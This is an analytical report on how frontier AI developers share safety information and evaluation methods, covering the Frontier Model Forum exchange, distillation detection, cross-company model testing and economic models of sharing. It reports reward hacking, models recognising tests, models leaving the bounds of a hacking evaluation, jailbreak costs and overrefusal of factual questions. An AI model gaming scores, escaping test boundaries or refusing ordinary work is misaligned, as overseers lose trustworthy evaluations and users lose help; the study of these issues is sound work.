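Even a visible breach would be hard to prove. Suppose a recipient puts a shared technique to commercial use in one case out of ten. In the other nine, it has a 40 percent chance of discovering the same technique independently within a year. If the technique then appears in its product, the probability that the company cheated is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40), or about 22 percent, so an accusation based on this evidence alone would usually be wrong. These numbers are invented, but independent discovery must be common because frontier developers hire from the same pool of researchers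 and read the same papers.

Shared data is easier to trace than shared ideas. A sender can put an invented sentence or a random string into a question set and later check whether a rival's model can complete it, which would suggest that the model was trained on the set. This fails if the recipient rewrites the questions before training. For most of what members exchange, the sender relies on the recipient's internal discipline, on employees who object, or on a lawsuit that forces the recipient to hand over its records.

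### Results of the first year

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories, and gave security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols" as examples. It said the information had supported members' efforts to make their models safer, and in May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not name any of these improvements, although a company would take little risk in describing a flaw it had already fixed.

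The update gives the most detail on dual-use prompts, which could come from someone with good or bad intentions. A security engineer and a criminal might both ask a model to find the weak points in a network. The Forum used the exchange to produce evaluation datasets and documents on emerging practice for how models should answer such prompts in biology and hacking. It planned to say more about them later in the year. Its list of publications, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes no title on the subject, but the Forum had also said that some of its tools would be too sensitive to release.

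Anthropic's public rules for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, give an idea of what a document of this kind might contain. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It blocks requests for ransomware and other plainly harmful work. Security professionals develop working exploits every day, but Anthropic expects to block requests for these too until it has better ways of knowing who is asking. The third group is lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic allows many of these but blocks a large share as a margin of safety. Requests in the last group, which includes debugging and secure coding, should go through.

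Developers have a practical reason to agree on what their models should refuse. If one company's model refuses to write exploits and another's writes them, attackers will use the second model, and so will many honest engineers. Anthropic's rules also depend on its competitors' models, because it tries to block searches for software flaws only when other widely available models couldn't find the same flaws. A shared dataset would let each company test whether its model refuses too little or too much. Among the reported results, these datasets are the clearest example of members using the exchange to improve safety evaluations.

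The results are hard to judge further because the Forum has released so little. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three documents about the agreement: the announcement, the February update and the May brief. The Forum has not published the text of the agreement, the number of items that members have shared, how quickly recipients act on a warning, or what happens to a member that misuses information. No independent assessment has appeared either. Meserole told Congress that sharing channels should favour "signal rather than volume", which is reasonable, since one warning about a jailbreak that works on every model is worth more than a hundred trivial ones. Still, the Forum could publish a yearly total of the warnings that led a recipient to find and fix a flaw in its own model, while giving attackers almost no information.

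An outside test gives some reason for doubt. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300. By then, Google had belonged to the exchange for sixteen months, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI.

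FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that developers already use in their products, so a shortage of known solutions doesn't seem to explain the gap between the models. Google may have received useful warnings and acted on them slowly, or decided that stronger filters would annoy too many users. The agreement lets members learn about weaknesses, but the Forum's account of it describes no obligation to fix them.

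### Sharing signs of distillation

The best-documented use of the exchange concerns the copying of models. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg's shorter version of the story, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

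Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a Frontier Model Forum brief published six weeks before the Bloomberg story, uses "adversarial" for copying that often relies on hidden or indirect access and often violates the teacher's terms of use.

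The most valuable outputs for a copier are a model's reasoning steps, which developers usually hide from users. A copier can ask the model to show its reasoning on difficult science problems, correct flawed reasoning, or grade answers and explain every mark. Another method is to train the copier's model until a separate program can no longer tell its answers from the original's. Students, teachers and software companies make many of the same requests for ordinary reasons, so a single company has trouble spotting a copier.

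Pooling information makes this easier. If a copier opens 900 accounts, 300 at each of three companies, and asks each account for a modest number of worked solutions, each company sees 300 slightly unusual customers. If the companies compare these accounts and find the same payment details or the same oddly phrased prompts at all three, they have good evidence of a single operation. Pooling helps less when the copier buys records of other people's conversations with a model, because those people were real customers. In September, Martindale (2026) identified this as the harder problem in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. By then, the companies had taken their complaints to the US authorities and China had threatened countermeasures.

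The Forum treats distillation as a safety issue because a student model can acquire the teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that state-linked hackers could use models that a foreign rival had improved by copying, and that if the rival released a copied model openly, anyone could misuse it without safeguards. Both dangers are plausible, particularly for coding skills that also help with hacking. But copying alone doesn't produce a frontier model. According to the Forum's brief, the result depends on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for training.

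But the companies also have a great deal of money at stake. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that researchers' use of distillation is widely considered legitimate as long as they aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. Under that convention, a harmless model that undercuts OpenAI on price is a problem, but a dangerous model may not be one if nobody sells it. Members may use shared information only for safety and security, but this rule doesn't separate safety from commercial motives, because blocking a copier's accounts protects both the public and the company's revenue.

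This information was easy to share partly because it concerned an outside party that all three companies regarded as an opponent. A list of suspicious accounts reveals nothing embarrassing about the sender's model and little about how the sender trained it, and it couldn't help anyone make a weapon. Each company could also expect useful information in return within days, since the same copiers were probably attacking the others.

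The result of a dangerous-capability evaluation has almost none of these advantages. A developer that tells its rivals "our new model can guide a novice through most of this procedure" admits a problem with its product and reveals how far its research has come. The details may be hazardous, and the rivals may have nothing comparable to offer in return. Members are therefore likely to share signs of distillation readily, jailbreaks somewhat less readily, and unfavourable results about their own unreleased models least readily.

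The April case fits that expectation but doesn't confirm it. It became public because people talked to journalists about a conflict with China, and they would have been much less likely to leak a story about three companies comparing virology scores. The Forum's update, published before the Bloomberg story, listed jailbreaks and safety protocols but didn't mention distillation. Without figures for each category, outsiders can't tell which kind of information companies share most.

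The companies don't expect to solve the problem by themselves. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what firms may tell one another under competition and export-control law, and added that guidance on adversarial distillation would be "especially valuable". In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) goes further, arguing that industry defences are necessary but insufficient and that the government should step in. It points out that large-scale copying still takes a lot of computing power, so export controls on chips would limit it directly.

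### Plans to admit other developers and governments

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that it would try out voluntary sharing with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other frontier developers. It also planned separate secure channels to governments and others "as needed". By early December 2026 it had not announced any outside participants.

xAI would be an obvious candidate, given how cheaply FAR.AI broke its Grok model. An attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, so a warning does the most good at the company that is least prepared for it. The same company may also be the least able to keep a secret. Current members would have to weigh the benefit of warning it against the chance that their jailbreaks would leak, and a company with fewer safety researchers would have less to give in return.

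Chinese developers are a harder case. They would benefit as much as anyone from a warning about a biological jailbreak that works on several models. But American members also use the exchange to catch Chinese companies copying their models through distillation, and OpenAI has publicly accused DeepSeek of this. To include a Chinese company, the Forum would need to share warnings about dangerous misuse separately from information about distillation, which it has not proposed.

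Meserole told Congress that sharing information with governments raises legal questions. A company that volunteers sensitive information to an agency may not know whether the agency could later have to make it public. He wanted clear rules on this, and he asked policymakers to build on existing channels, including the Forum's, before creating new ones. The Forum would itself gain importance if Congress followed this advice. He was probably right that new institutions take longer to earn trust, but trust between the Forum's members doesn't guarantee that a government will learn what it needs to know.

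For safety evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum's plans for shared tools may matter more than its plans for new participants. In May the Forum described using its infrastructure to "develop, host and distribute" a wider range of safety tools. So far it has mostly passed on what its members chose to send. If it maintained its own collection of sensitive tests, a company without a team of virologists could run the same biology evaluation as Google or OpenAI, and the supply of tests would depend less on rivals' willingness to share them.

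Three of the six members are meanwhile planning a self-regulatory body, SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. If SAFA sets standards for safety evaluations, the three could settle important questions about testing outside the Forum, without Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

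## Sharing methods: joint guidance, private test sets and tests of a rival's model

Outsiders can see little of what passes through the Forum's confidential exchange, but developers also share testing know-how in ways that leave a public record. They write joint guidance, which describes methods without revealing test questions. They also submit models to organisations that give them a score but keep the questions secret. Occasionally, developers test one another's models, and the tester shares the results with its rival but not its questions or tools.

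### How the Forum writes guidance

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024) sets out practices that its member companies had in common, based on interviews and workshops with their safety experts. The advice is fairly basic by today's standards. Developers should, according to the brief, consult specialists throughout and test both the underlying model and the whole product, including its filters. They should often measure marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the help someone could already get from a web search. They should ask for the same thing in several ways, because a small change of wording can shift a score a lot. The brief also suggests publishing some test questions and hiding the rest, so that outside experts can judge a test without spoiling all of it.

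In its more technical April 2025 report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep a "low-refusal" version of a model for testing only. Safety training can hide abilities that an attacker could recover with a jailbreak or a little extra training, and a test of the ordinary version would miss them. The Forum also advises developers to leave a margin for prompting techniques invented after release, and to treat a result as valid for a limited time. Testers can compare novices with human experts. If a novice using the model still does much worse than an expert, the bottleneck probably remains. The report estimates that a comparison with an older model takes days, and that a bottleneck test takes roughly a few days to a couple of weeks.

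Four months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) covered outside testers, who can check a developer's work, apply their own methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. When they repeat a developer's tests, they usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repeating a test can expose coding mistakes or a score that depends on one particular wording. Reviewing a test's design can show, for example, that it measures skill at hacking puzzles rather than the ability to attack a real network.

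The Forum calls the April report "a field-wide perspective, not a description of any single organization's methodology", so a reader who finds that "some developers" do something can't tell whether that means one company or five, or whether those companies have the best tests. Guidance about shared practice may also leave out a method that only one member uses, or describe it only vaguely, even if it works better than everyone else's.

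A developer that preregisters a test writes down its method and scoring rules before it starts, so that it can't change them afterwards to suit the results. The Forum explains the advantages clearly in its report, then adds that preregistration "may sometimes be undesirable" because testers often discover flaws in a design only while using it. Both points are true, but a company could cite the passage to justify either preregistering a test or not doing so.

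### Which advice a developer can use

A developer can follow the advice to vary the wording of prompts without any private details. It can write each question in five ways, run all five and report the spread. If the scores are 41, 44, 47, 52 and 56 percent, the average is 48, and a rival that used only the first wording would report a score seven points lower. Knowing which wordings produce the highest scores would save time, but the developer can find them by experiment.

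The advice on elicitation is harder to follow. The Frontier Model Forum says developers should try as hard to draw out a model's capabilities as the relevant attackers realistically would with their resources. A developer must therefore decide how many hours to spend on prompts, how much computing power to allow for each attempt, and whether to train the model further and on what data. The report gives no figures for any of these, so a company that spent 20 hours and one that spent 2,000 could both say they had followed the advice.

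The same is true of the low-refusal model. Any developer can train one, since it holds its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But it can't learn from the report how much extra training other companies needed before the scores stopped rising. A Forum member might get that answer from a rival through the confidential exchange. A smaller developer outside the Forum would have to guess, although it probably needs the answer most.

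A developer working alone can sometimes be more specific, because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) focuses on the *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software that let a model carry out a long task. A model that can keep notes and retry failed steps may finish a job that it never completes in a simpler harness.

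OpenAI argues that testers should choose the harness to suit the claim they want to make. To measure the most a model can do, they should use the strongest set-up a capable user could plausibly build. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. To test safeguards, they should build the best attack the relevant adversary has the means to build.

As evidence, the playbook cites hacking tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score there was not an upper limit on the model's ability.

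OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 4 percent of attempts, and each attempt costs $20. An attacker who can keep trying pays an average of $500 for a success, even though a score of 4 percent looks reassuring.

Other figures show why testers need to read what a model did as well as its score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that some of the successes came from *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by suggesting that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of the samples its reasoning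 contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised it was being tested.

A small developer could turn much of this into a reporting checklist covering the budget, the number of attempts, the tools, the refusals and the successes that reviewers rejected. But OpenAI keeps part of its method private too. It gives evaluators "specific maximum-elicitation guidance" that the playbook doesn't reproduce, and it makes its proposed reporting standard subject to security and confidentiality concerns. It also asks outside testers to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, and offers the open-source version as a possible common harness for comparing different companies' models. Codex is a sensible baseline for OpenAI's models because customers use it, but it might favour those models in comparisons with other companies' models.

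### Questions that stay with a host

A neutral host can let developers benefit from a good test without giving them copies of it. The host writes or collects the questions, sends them to each developer's model, grades the answers and returns a score. Six developers can then learn how their models compare on the same test.

MLCommons uses a version of this design for AILuminate. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons. MLCommons makes half of them available for practice and keeps the other 12,000 hidden for the official test, which it runs itself. It uses a group of AI models to judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, then turns the rate of violations into one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. A model can get the top grade only if fewer than one in a thousand of its answers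 break the rules. Most of the lower grades depend on how the model compares with a set of reference models.

AILuminate can't measure how much a model could help an attacker who had removed its safeguards. A host that tested for this would need much tighter security, because the test questions could be dangerous. The Forum would need that kind of security to carry out its plan to host sensitive tests for its members.

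Hosting prevents only some leaks. Frontier developers rarely hand over their weights, so the host usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers. If the developer stores incoming requests, it has the whole hidden set after a single run. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions or training on them. The two sides can also run the test in a sealed computing environment that neither can look into, though this takes more engineering.

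The host can look for leaks by adding new questions of the same difficulty. If a model does much better on last year's questions than on the new ones, someone has probably trained it on the old set. The host can then replace the old questions, but this gets expensive when only specialists can write them. At an assumed $500 per question, replacing a set the size of the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test would cost $161,000.

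A developer can also fit its model to a test without seeing any of the questions, by getting scores for many versions and picking the one with the result it wants. Suppose a hidden test of a dangerous ability has 200 questions, and the developer has trained 20 versions of a model that would each score 60 percent on an unlimited number of such questions. On 200 questions, chance typically moves each score by √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 scores will on average fall about 1.87 times that amount below 60, at roughly 53.5 percent. A developer with a threshold at 55 could release that version and truthfully report that it scored below the threshold, even though it would be just as dangerous as the other 19.

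Real versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller. But the effect gets worse if the developer uses each score to decide how to train the next version. A host can limit the number of submissions, publish the result of every run, or report only broad grades, as MLCommons does. Most small changes to a model don't change its broad grade, so the developer has less to optimise against.

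Both sides also have to trust the host. A developer gives it answers from a model that may not be public yet, and expects it to keep those answers from rivals. The rivals have to trust that the host won't grade the companies that fund it too leniently. A developer that receives only a score can't check the grading, so if the grader mistakes careful answers for harmful ones, the developer may spend months fixing a fault that doesn't exist.

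### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI found errors of this kind when it tested Anthropic's models in the summer of 2025. Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings in late August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI compared the results with those of two of its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering, and two of its non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

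| Test | What OpenAI did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Put a password in the model's instructions and tried to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks | Asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised forms | The reasoning models and both Claude models mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to fool |
| Factual questions | Asked for facts without letting the model search the web | The Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less and invented more |
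| Scheming | Ran 13 scenarios 100 times each, looking for misconduct and lies about it | Almost no difference between the two companies |

The scheming scenarios give a model an incentive to misbehave. In one, the model gets access to a powerful tool only if it promises a supervisor not to use it for a certain purpose, or not to use it at all. It then faces a situation where breaking the promise would lead to a much better outcome. In another, the testers give the model an impossible programming task and check whether it claims to have finished.

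In the jailbreak test, o3 and o4-mini at first seemed slightly more robust than the Claude models. When OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures, they concluded that errors by the automatic grader explained most of the gap. One prompt asked how a landlord could politely turn away families and disabled people. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful ways to choose a tenant and explained the duties under fair housing law.

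The choice of tests probably helped Claude elsewhere. For a test of conflicting instructions, people had searched for conversations that broke particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations word for word to the Claude models. Claude did very well, as OpenAI expected, because nobody had searched for Claude's weak points. OpenAI had likewise developed almost all of the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. A developer that reuses its tests on a rival's model therefore tends to find the weaknesses it already knows about. To find new ones, it would have to attack the rival's model from scratch, which takes much longer.

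Anthropic's half of the exchange covered misuse, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned and that o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models better at resisting jailbreaks. Their agreement is some evidence for this because they ran different tests, although o4-mini, a reasoning model, did poorly on misuse.

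OpenAI already knew about many of the problems that Anthropic found. It seems to have gained more from scenarios outside its usual range, such as whistleblowing and what Anthropic called bizarre behaviour. OpenAI also reported that the tests were fairly easy to run and that shared testing software would make another round easier. Anthropic has since released software of this kind called Petri, which its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as an open-source tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models. Any developer can use Petri without asking Anthropic for access to its private tests.

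All the models were already on sale, so the exchange came too late to affect their release. OpenAI had also launched a newer model, GPT-5, before the results came out. Tests before release would be more useful for safety, but the developer would have to show a competitor an unfinished product. Even access to public models can cause friction. Anthropic later revoked the API access of another team at OpenAI, saying OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the revocation was unrelated to the tests.

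Relaxing safeguards for a tester has its own risks. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went outside the intended boundaries of a hacking evaluation. OpenAI blamed a combination of the test set-ups, the controls and the models' growing abilities. A developer that gives a rival access to a model with weaker safeguards has to trust the rival to contain the model as well as to keep information confidential.

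Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told reporters in 2025 that he hoped such tests would become a "regular practice". iAfrica reported that both companies planned to extend them to areas such as bias and mental health, and hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would do something similar. The two companies do not appear to have published a second round. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was working with both rivals on safety measures. Neither development is a regular programme of testing.

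### Joint tests by governments

Government testing bodies have tried a different approach, in which several teams test the same model and compare findings. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

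In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had made public. They examined its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text. They found that minor differences in method could change the results, as could techniques for making the model run more efficiently. Later exercises covered more languages, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps.

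Public weights made this much easier, because each team could run the model itself and look for the cause when results differed. Two developers that keep their weights secret can't do the same. If OpenAI and Google report different scores for their own models, the gap could come from the models, the tests or both.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members have since agreed on several principles. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe each test separately along with the elicitation they used, and check for errors by reading transcripts or similar means. They should also decide in advance whether to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use. The members did not settle what information evaluators should share when it might help others reproduce a dangerous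 capability, so the principles are harder to apply to the tests that matter most for severe risks.

### Why scores from different developers are hard to compare

The Frontier Model Forum warned in April 2025 that developers may run and score the same benchmark inconsistently. The Forum later reported that a tester may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules to repeat a rival's test properly, and that these are often hard to obtain.

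A hypothetical example shows how large the differences can be. Two developers, A and B, have equally capable models and give them the same 100 hacking tasks. With a budget of 10 million tokens per task, either model can solve 30. Developer A uses that budget, but its model refuses 5 tasks it could have solved, which A counts as failures. Developer B allows 100 million tokens per task and gets the largest improvement AISI found, 59 percent, which brings its total to about 48. B's automatic grader also gives credit for 10 more tasks in which the model found a file containing the answer.

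| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved with 10 million tokens | 30 | 30 |
| Gain from the larger budget | 0 | +18 |
| Refusals counted as failures | −5 | 0 |
| Shortcuts counted as successes | 0 | +10 |
| Reported score | 25 | 58 |

If both companies have promised stronger safeguards at a score of 50, B will add them and A won't, even though the models are equally dangerous. Someone who saw only the scores might also conclude that B had been more reckless, when B had tested more thoroughly in one respect but graded more carelessly.

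The developers could remove part of this gap without sharing anything sensitive. If A disclosed its 5 refusals and B disclosed its 10 shortcuts, readers could account for 15 of the 33 points, though A would still have to run the refused tasks on a low-refusal model to find out whether it could solve them. The other 18 points come from the token budget. Disclosing the budgets wouldn't remove them, because A still wouldn't know how its own model would have done with B's budget, which was ten times as large. A would have to rerun the test with that budget, or B would have to report what its model achieved with 10 million tokens.

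Tools are harder to equalise. In one of OpenAI's 2025 tests, a model had to act as a mathematics tutor without giving away the answer. OpenAI's models accept a *developer message*, a layer of instructions between the system's and the user's. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the developer message out of the main comparison. That made the comparison fairer, but the scores then didn't measure how OpenAI's models perform with a protection that real products can use.

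The developers could compare their set-ups by testing the same public model, without disclosing their prompts or other details of how the set-ups work. Suppose an older open model solves 15 of the 100 tasks in A's harness and 35 in B's. B's set-up more than doubles the score of a model that neither company made, so most of the gap between 25 and 58 probably comes from the difference in set-ups. The check is imperfect, since a company may have tuned its harness in ways that help its own model more than others. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant details available, and an older model might gain less from this.

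Graders need a similar check. The two companies could grade the same few hundred answers to harmless questions, compare marks, and look into the disagreements. The companies would also need to use the same tasks, which again raises the problem of sharing dangerous questions, unless a host runs the tasks.

All of this has to happen again whenever the test changes. When METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested earlier models, so that readers could tell an improvement in the models from a change in the measurement. METR could do this because it controlled the whole series of tests. To do the same, six competing developers would have to change their tests together or keep running the old version alongside the new one.

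## Why a developer shares with its rivals or holds back

Rerunning old tests, grading a rival model's answers and writing up a new jailbreak all cost a developer money, and its competitors get much of the benefit. The developer still has two selfish reasons to do the work. It hopes to get findings in return, which may save it months of testing or reveal a danger it had missed. It also wants to prevent an accident at another company that would damage the whole industry.

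Fear of such an accident can justify warning rivals even if they never share a warning in return. Suppose a catastrophe involving one company's model would cost each of the others $10 billion in delayed releases and new restrictions. A warning that lowers the chance of the catastrophe by one in 10,000 is then worth $1 million to the company that sends it. Smaller failures can give a company reason to withhold a warning, because a rival embarrassed by its chatbot may lose customers to the company that kept quiet.

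Sharing also takes work and carries risks. Staff have to write up the finding, remove trade secrets and get approval from lawyers. Rivals may learn that the sender's model is dangerous, or that its research is further ahead than they thought. A written warning also proves that the company knew about a danger, which could matter if someone later sues. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged much of this in its May 2026 brief, warning that sharing soon loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

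### A small model of the choice

A simple model illustrates when these drawbacks outweigh the benefits. An exchange has *n* members, each with one finding per round. When a member shares its finding, each of the other members gains *b* and the sender loses *c*. If everyone shares, each member receives *n* − 1 findings and sends one, for a net gain of (*n* − 1)*b* − *c* per round. With six members, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, the net gain is 5 − 2 = 3.

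A member that withholds its finding still receives the other five, so it gains 5 in that round instead of 3. But the other members notice with probability *q*, and if they do, they exclude it permanently. How much this threat matters depends on *d*, the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. If *d* is 0.9, a benefit in the next round counts for 90 percent of the same benefit now. A company has a low *d* if it is impatient or expects the exchange to collapse soon.

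A member in good standing can look forward to a gain of 3 in every later round. Those gains are worth 3*d* + 3*d*² + 3*d*³ and so on, which adds up to 3*d*/(1 − *d*). Withholding puts this sum at risk with probability *q*. Sharing therefore pays if the expected loss from exclusion is at least as large as the cost saved:

*q* × *d*((*n* − 1)*b* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *c*

Solving for *d* gives the lowest weight on the future at which sharing pays:

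*d* ≥ *c* / (*c* + *q*((*n* − 1)*b* − *c*))

If the others always notice withholding, the minimum *d* for sharing is 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40, which most companies would meet. If they notice one time in ten, the minimum is 2/(2 + 0.3), or about 0.87. A company that sees a 15 percent chance in each round that the exchange will end can't have a *d* above 0.85. It would share in the first case and withhold in the second.

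The next table starts from the case where the others notice one time in ten and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Lowest *d* at which sharing pays |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.87 |
| The others notice three times in ten | 0.69 |
| The cost of sharing falls from 2 to 1 | 0.71 |
| Membership doubles to twelve | 0.69 |
| Two of the six never share, and the others tolerate it | 0.95 |
| The member already knows half of what the others send | 0.98 |
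| The others also expel an honest member by mistake in one round out of twenty | 0.98 |

A developer well ahead of its rivals has the least reason to share because it already knows much of what they send, even though they need its findings most. Mistaken expulsions do a lot of damage because they leave honest members with less to gain from staying honest. The exchange therefore can't make up for poor detection of dishonest members by punishing people on thin evidence.

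The model probably overstates how well exclusion would deter developers from withholding information. An expelled developer would stop receiving warnings about flaws in its own AI systems, and a resulting accident could hurt the other developers too. They might well forgive a developer that withholds information for this reason, and a developer that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from withholding it.

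### Why silence about an evaluation is hard to notice

The chance that a developer will be caught withholding information depends on the kind of information. A bank that hides a break-in may be exposed when stolen card numbers turn up for sale and customers complain. A developer that hides a jailbreak of a public model also runs some risk, since outside researchers can find the same technique and ask how long the company has known. And if people trying to copy models target several developers at once, one that reports no suspicious accounts will look odd to the others.

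A developer can withhold the result of an internal evaluation without its rivals knowing that it ran the test. If it sends them nothing, they can't tell whether it found no danger, used a test too weak to reveal one, or kept the result to itself. Withholding is hardest to detect when the model is unreleased, because nobody else can test it.

If a developer describes the evaluation in a public report months later, its rivals can see that it kept something back. But a company that finds a dangerous ability in March and publishes in June can say it was still checking the result. By June, a rival may have released a model with the same ability.

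### What economists found about security information

Economists began modelling a similar problem after 1998, when the US government began encouraging companies to share information about attacks on their computers. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on protecting their data. When one firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other.

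In an invented example of Gordon and colleagues' simplest case, two firms would each spend $10 million on protection if neither shared what it learned. If both share half of what they learn, each can spend about $6.7 million and get the other $3.3 million of protection from its partner. If the first firm then stops sharing, the second must spend $10 million again. The second still shares half of what it learns, so the first needs to spend only $5 million, about $1.7 million less than when both shared. The second spends $10 million whether it shares or not, so it has no reason to continue. Gordon and colleagues conclude that voluntary sharing falls to zero without some extra incentive, although both firms would be better off if someone could enforce sharing.

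In their model, a firm withholds information even though sharing it takes no effort, because a partner that knows less will spend more, and the firm can benefit from that spending. Similarly, a developer that kept its biology test to itself might lead a rival to build another one, and then receive the rival's test through the exchange.

The two firms in the model play only once, whereas the Forum's members deal with one another year after year and can respond to a rival that gives nothing. This gives AI developers more reason to share than the firms in the model have. But each firm in the model also learns how much the other shares before it decides what to spend. AI developers usually can't see how much a rival shares, which gives them less reason to share.

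Gordon and colleagues also assume that a break-in at one firm doesn't affect the other's profits. They point out that a firm has a further reason to withhold information if it gains from a rival's misfortune. AI developers could gain or lose from a rival's failure, since a small failure may move customers to a competitor, while a catastrophe could bring restrictions on everyone.

The model fits AI worst in its treatment of who suffers the harm. In one example, sharing leads a firm to cut its own security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and the chance of a break-in rises from about 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm is still better off because it saves more on security than it loses through extra break-ins. But that calculation covers only the firms' own losses, and most victims of a biological attack would have no connection with any AI company. A developer that received a good test from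 a rival and did less testing of its own could save money while making the public less safe.

Gordon and colleagues suggest restoring the incentive to share by charging each member for the losses its partners suffer, minus the losses they would expect if everyone shared and spent the ideal amount. A firm that withheld a warning would then pay for the resulting losses. The body in charge would need to know how likely a break-in was at each firm and how much it would cost. It might make a reasonable estimate for common kinds of fraud, but nobody has the data to do this for a catastrophe that has never happened.

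Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers. In their model, two firms sell competing products, and each chooses how much to invest in security and how much information to share before setting its prices. Sharing can hurt a firm because the information may leak and frighten customers away. But it also makes customers more confident in the rival, so the rival can charge more, which lets the firm that shared raise its own prices too.

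Firms whose products are close substitutes gain most from this easing of price competition, so in the model the closest competitors share the most. Large firms share more than small ones because they earn the benefit on more sales. Firms that choose for themselves how much to share still share less than would maximise their combined profits, and even the profit-maximising amount is too little for society as a whole.

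Gal-Or and Ghose's model implies that frontier developers should share a great deal, because they are large and sell similar products. However, Gal-Or and Ghose also find that firms share nothing if sharing doesn't raise demand, and it can raise demand only if customers know about it. Customers of OpenAI or Google can't see what passes through the Forum, and probably few choose an AI model on that basis.

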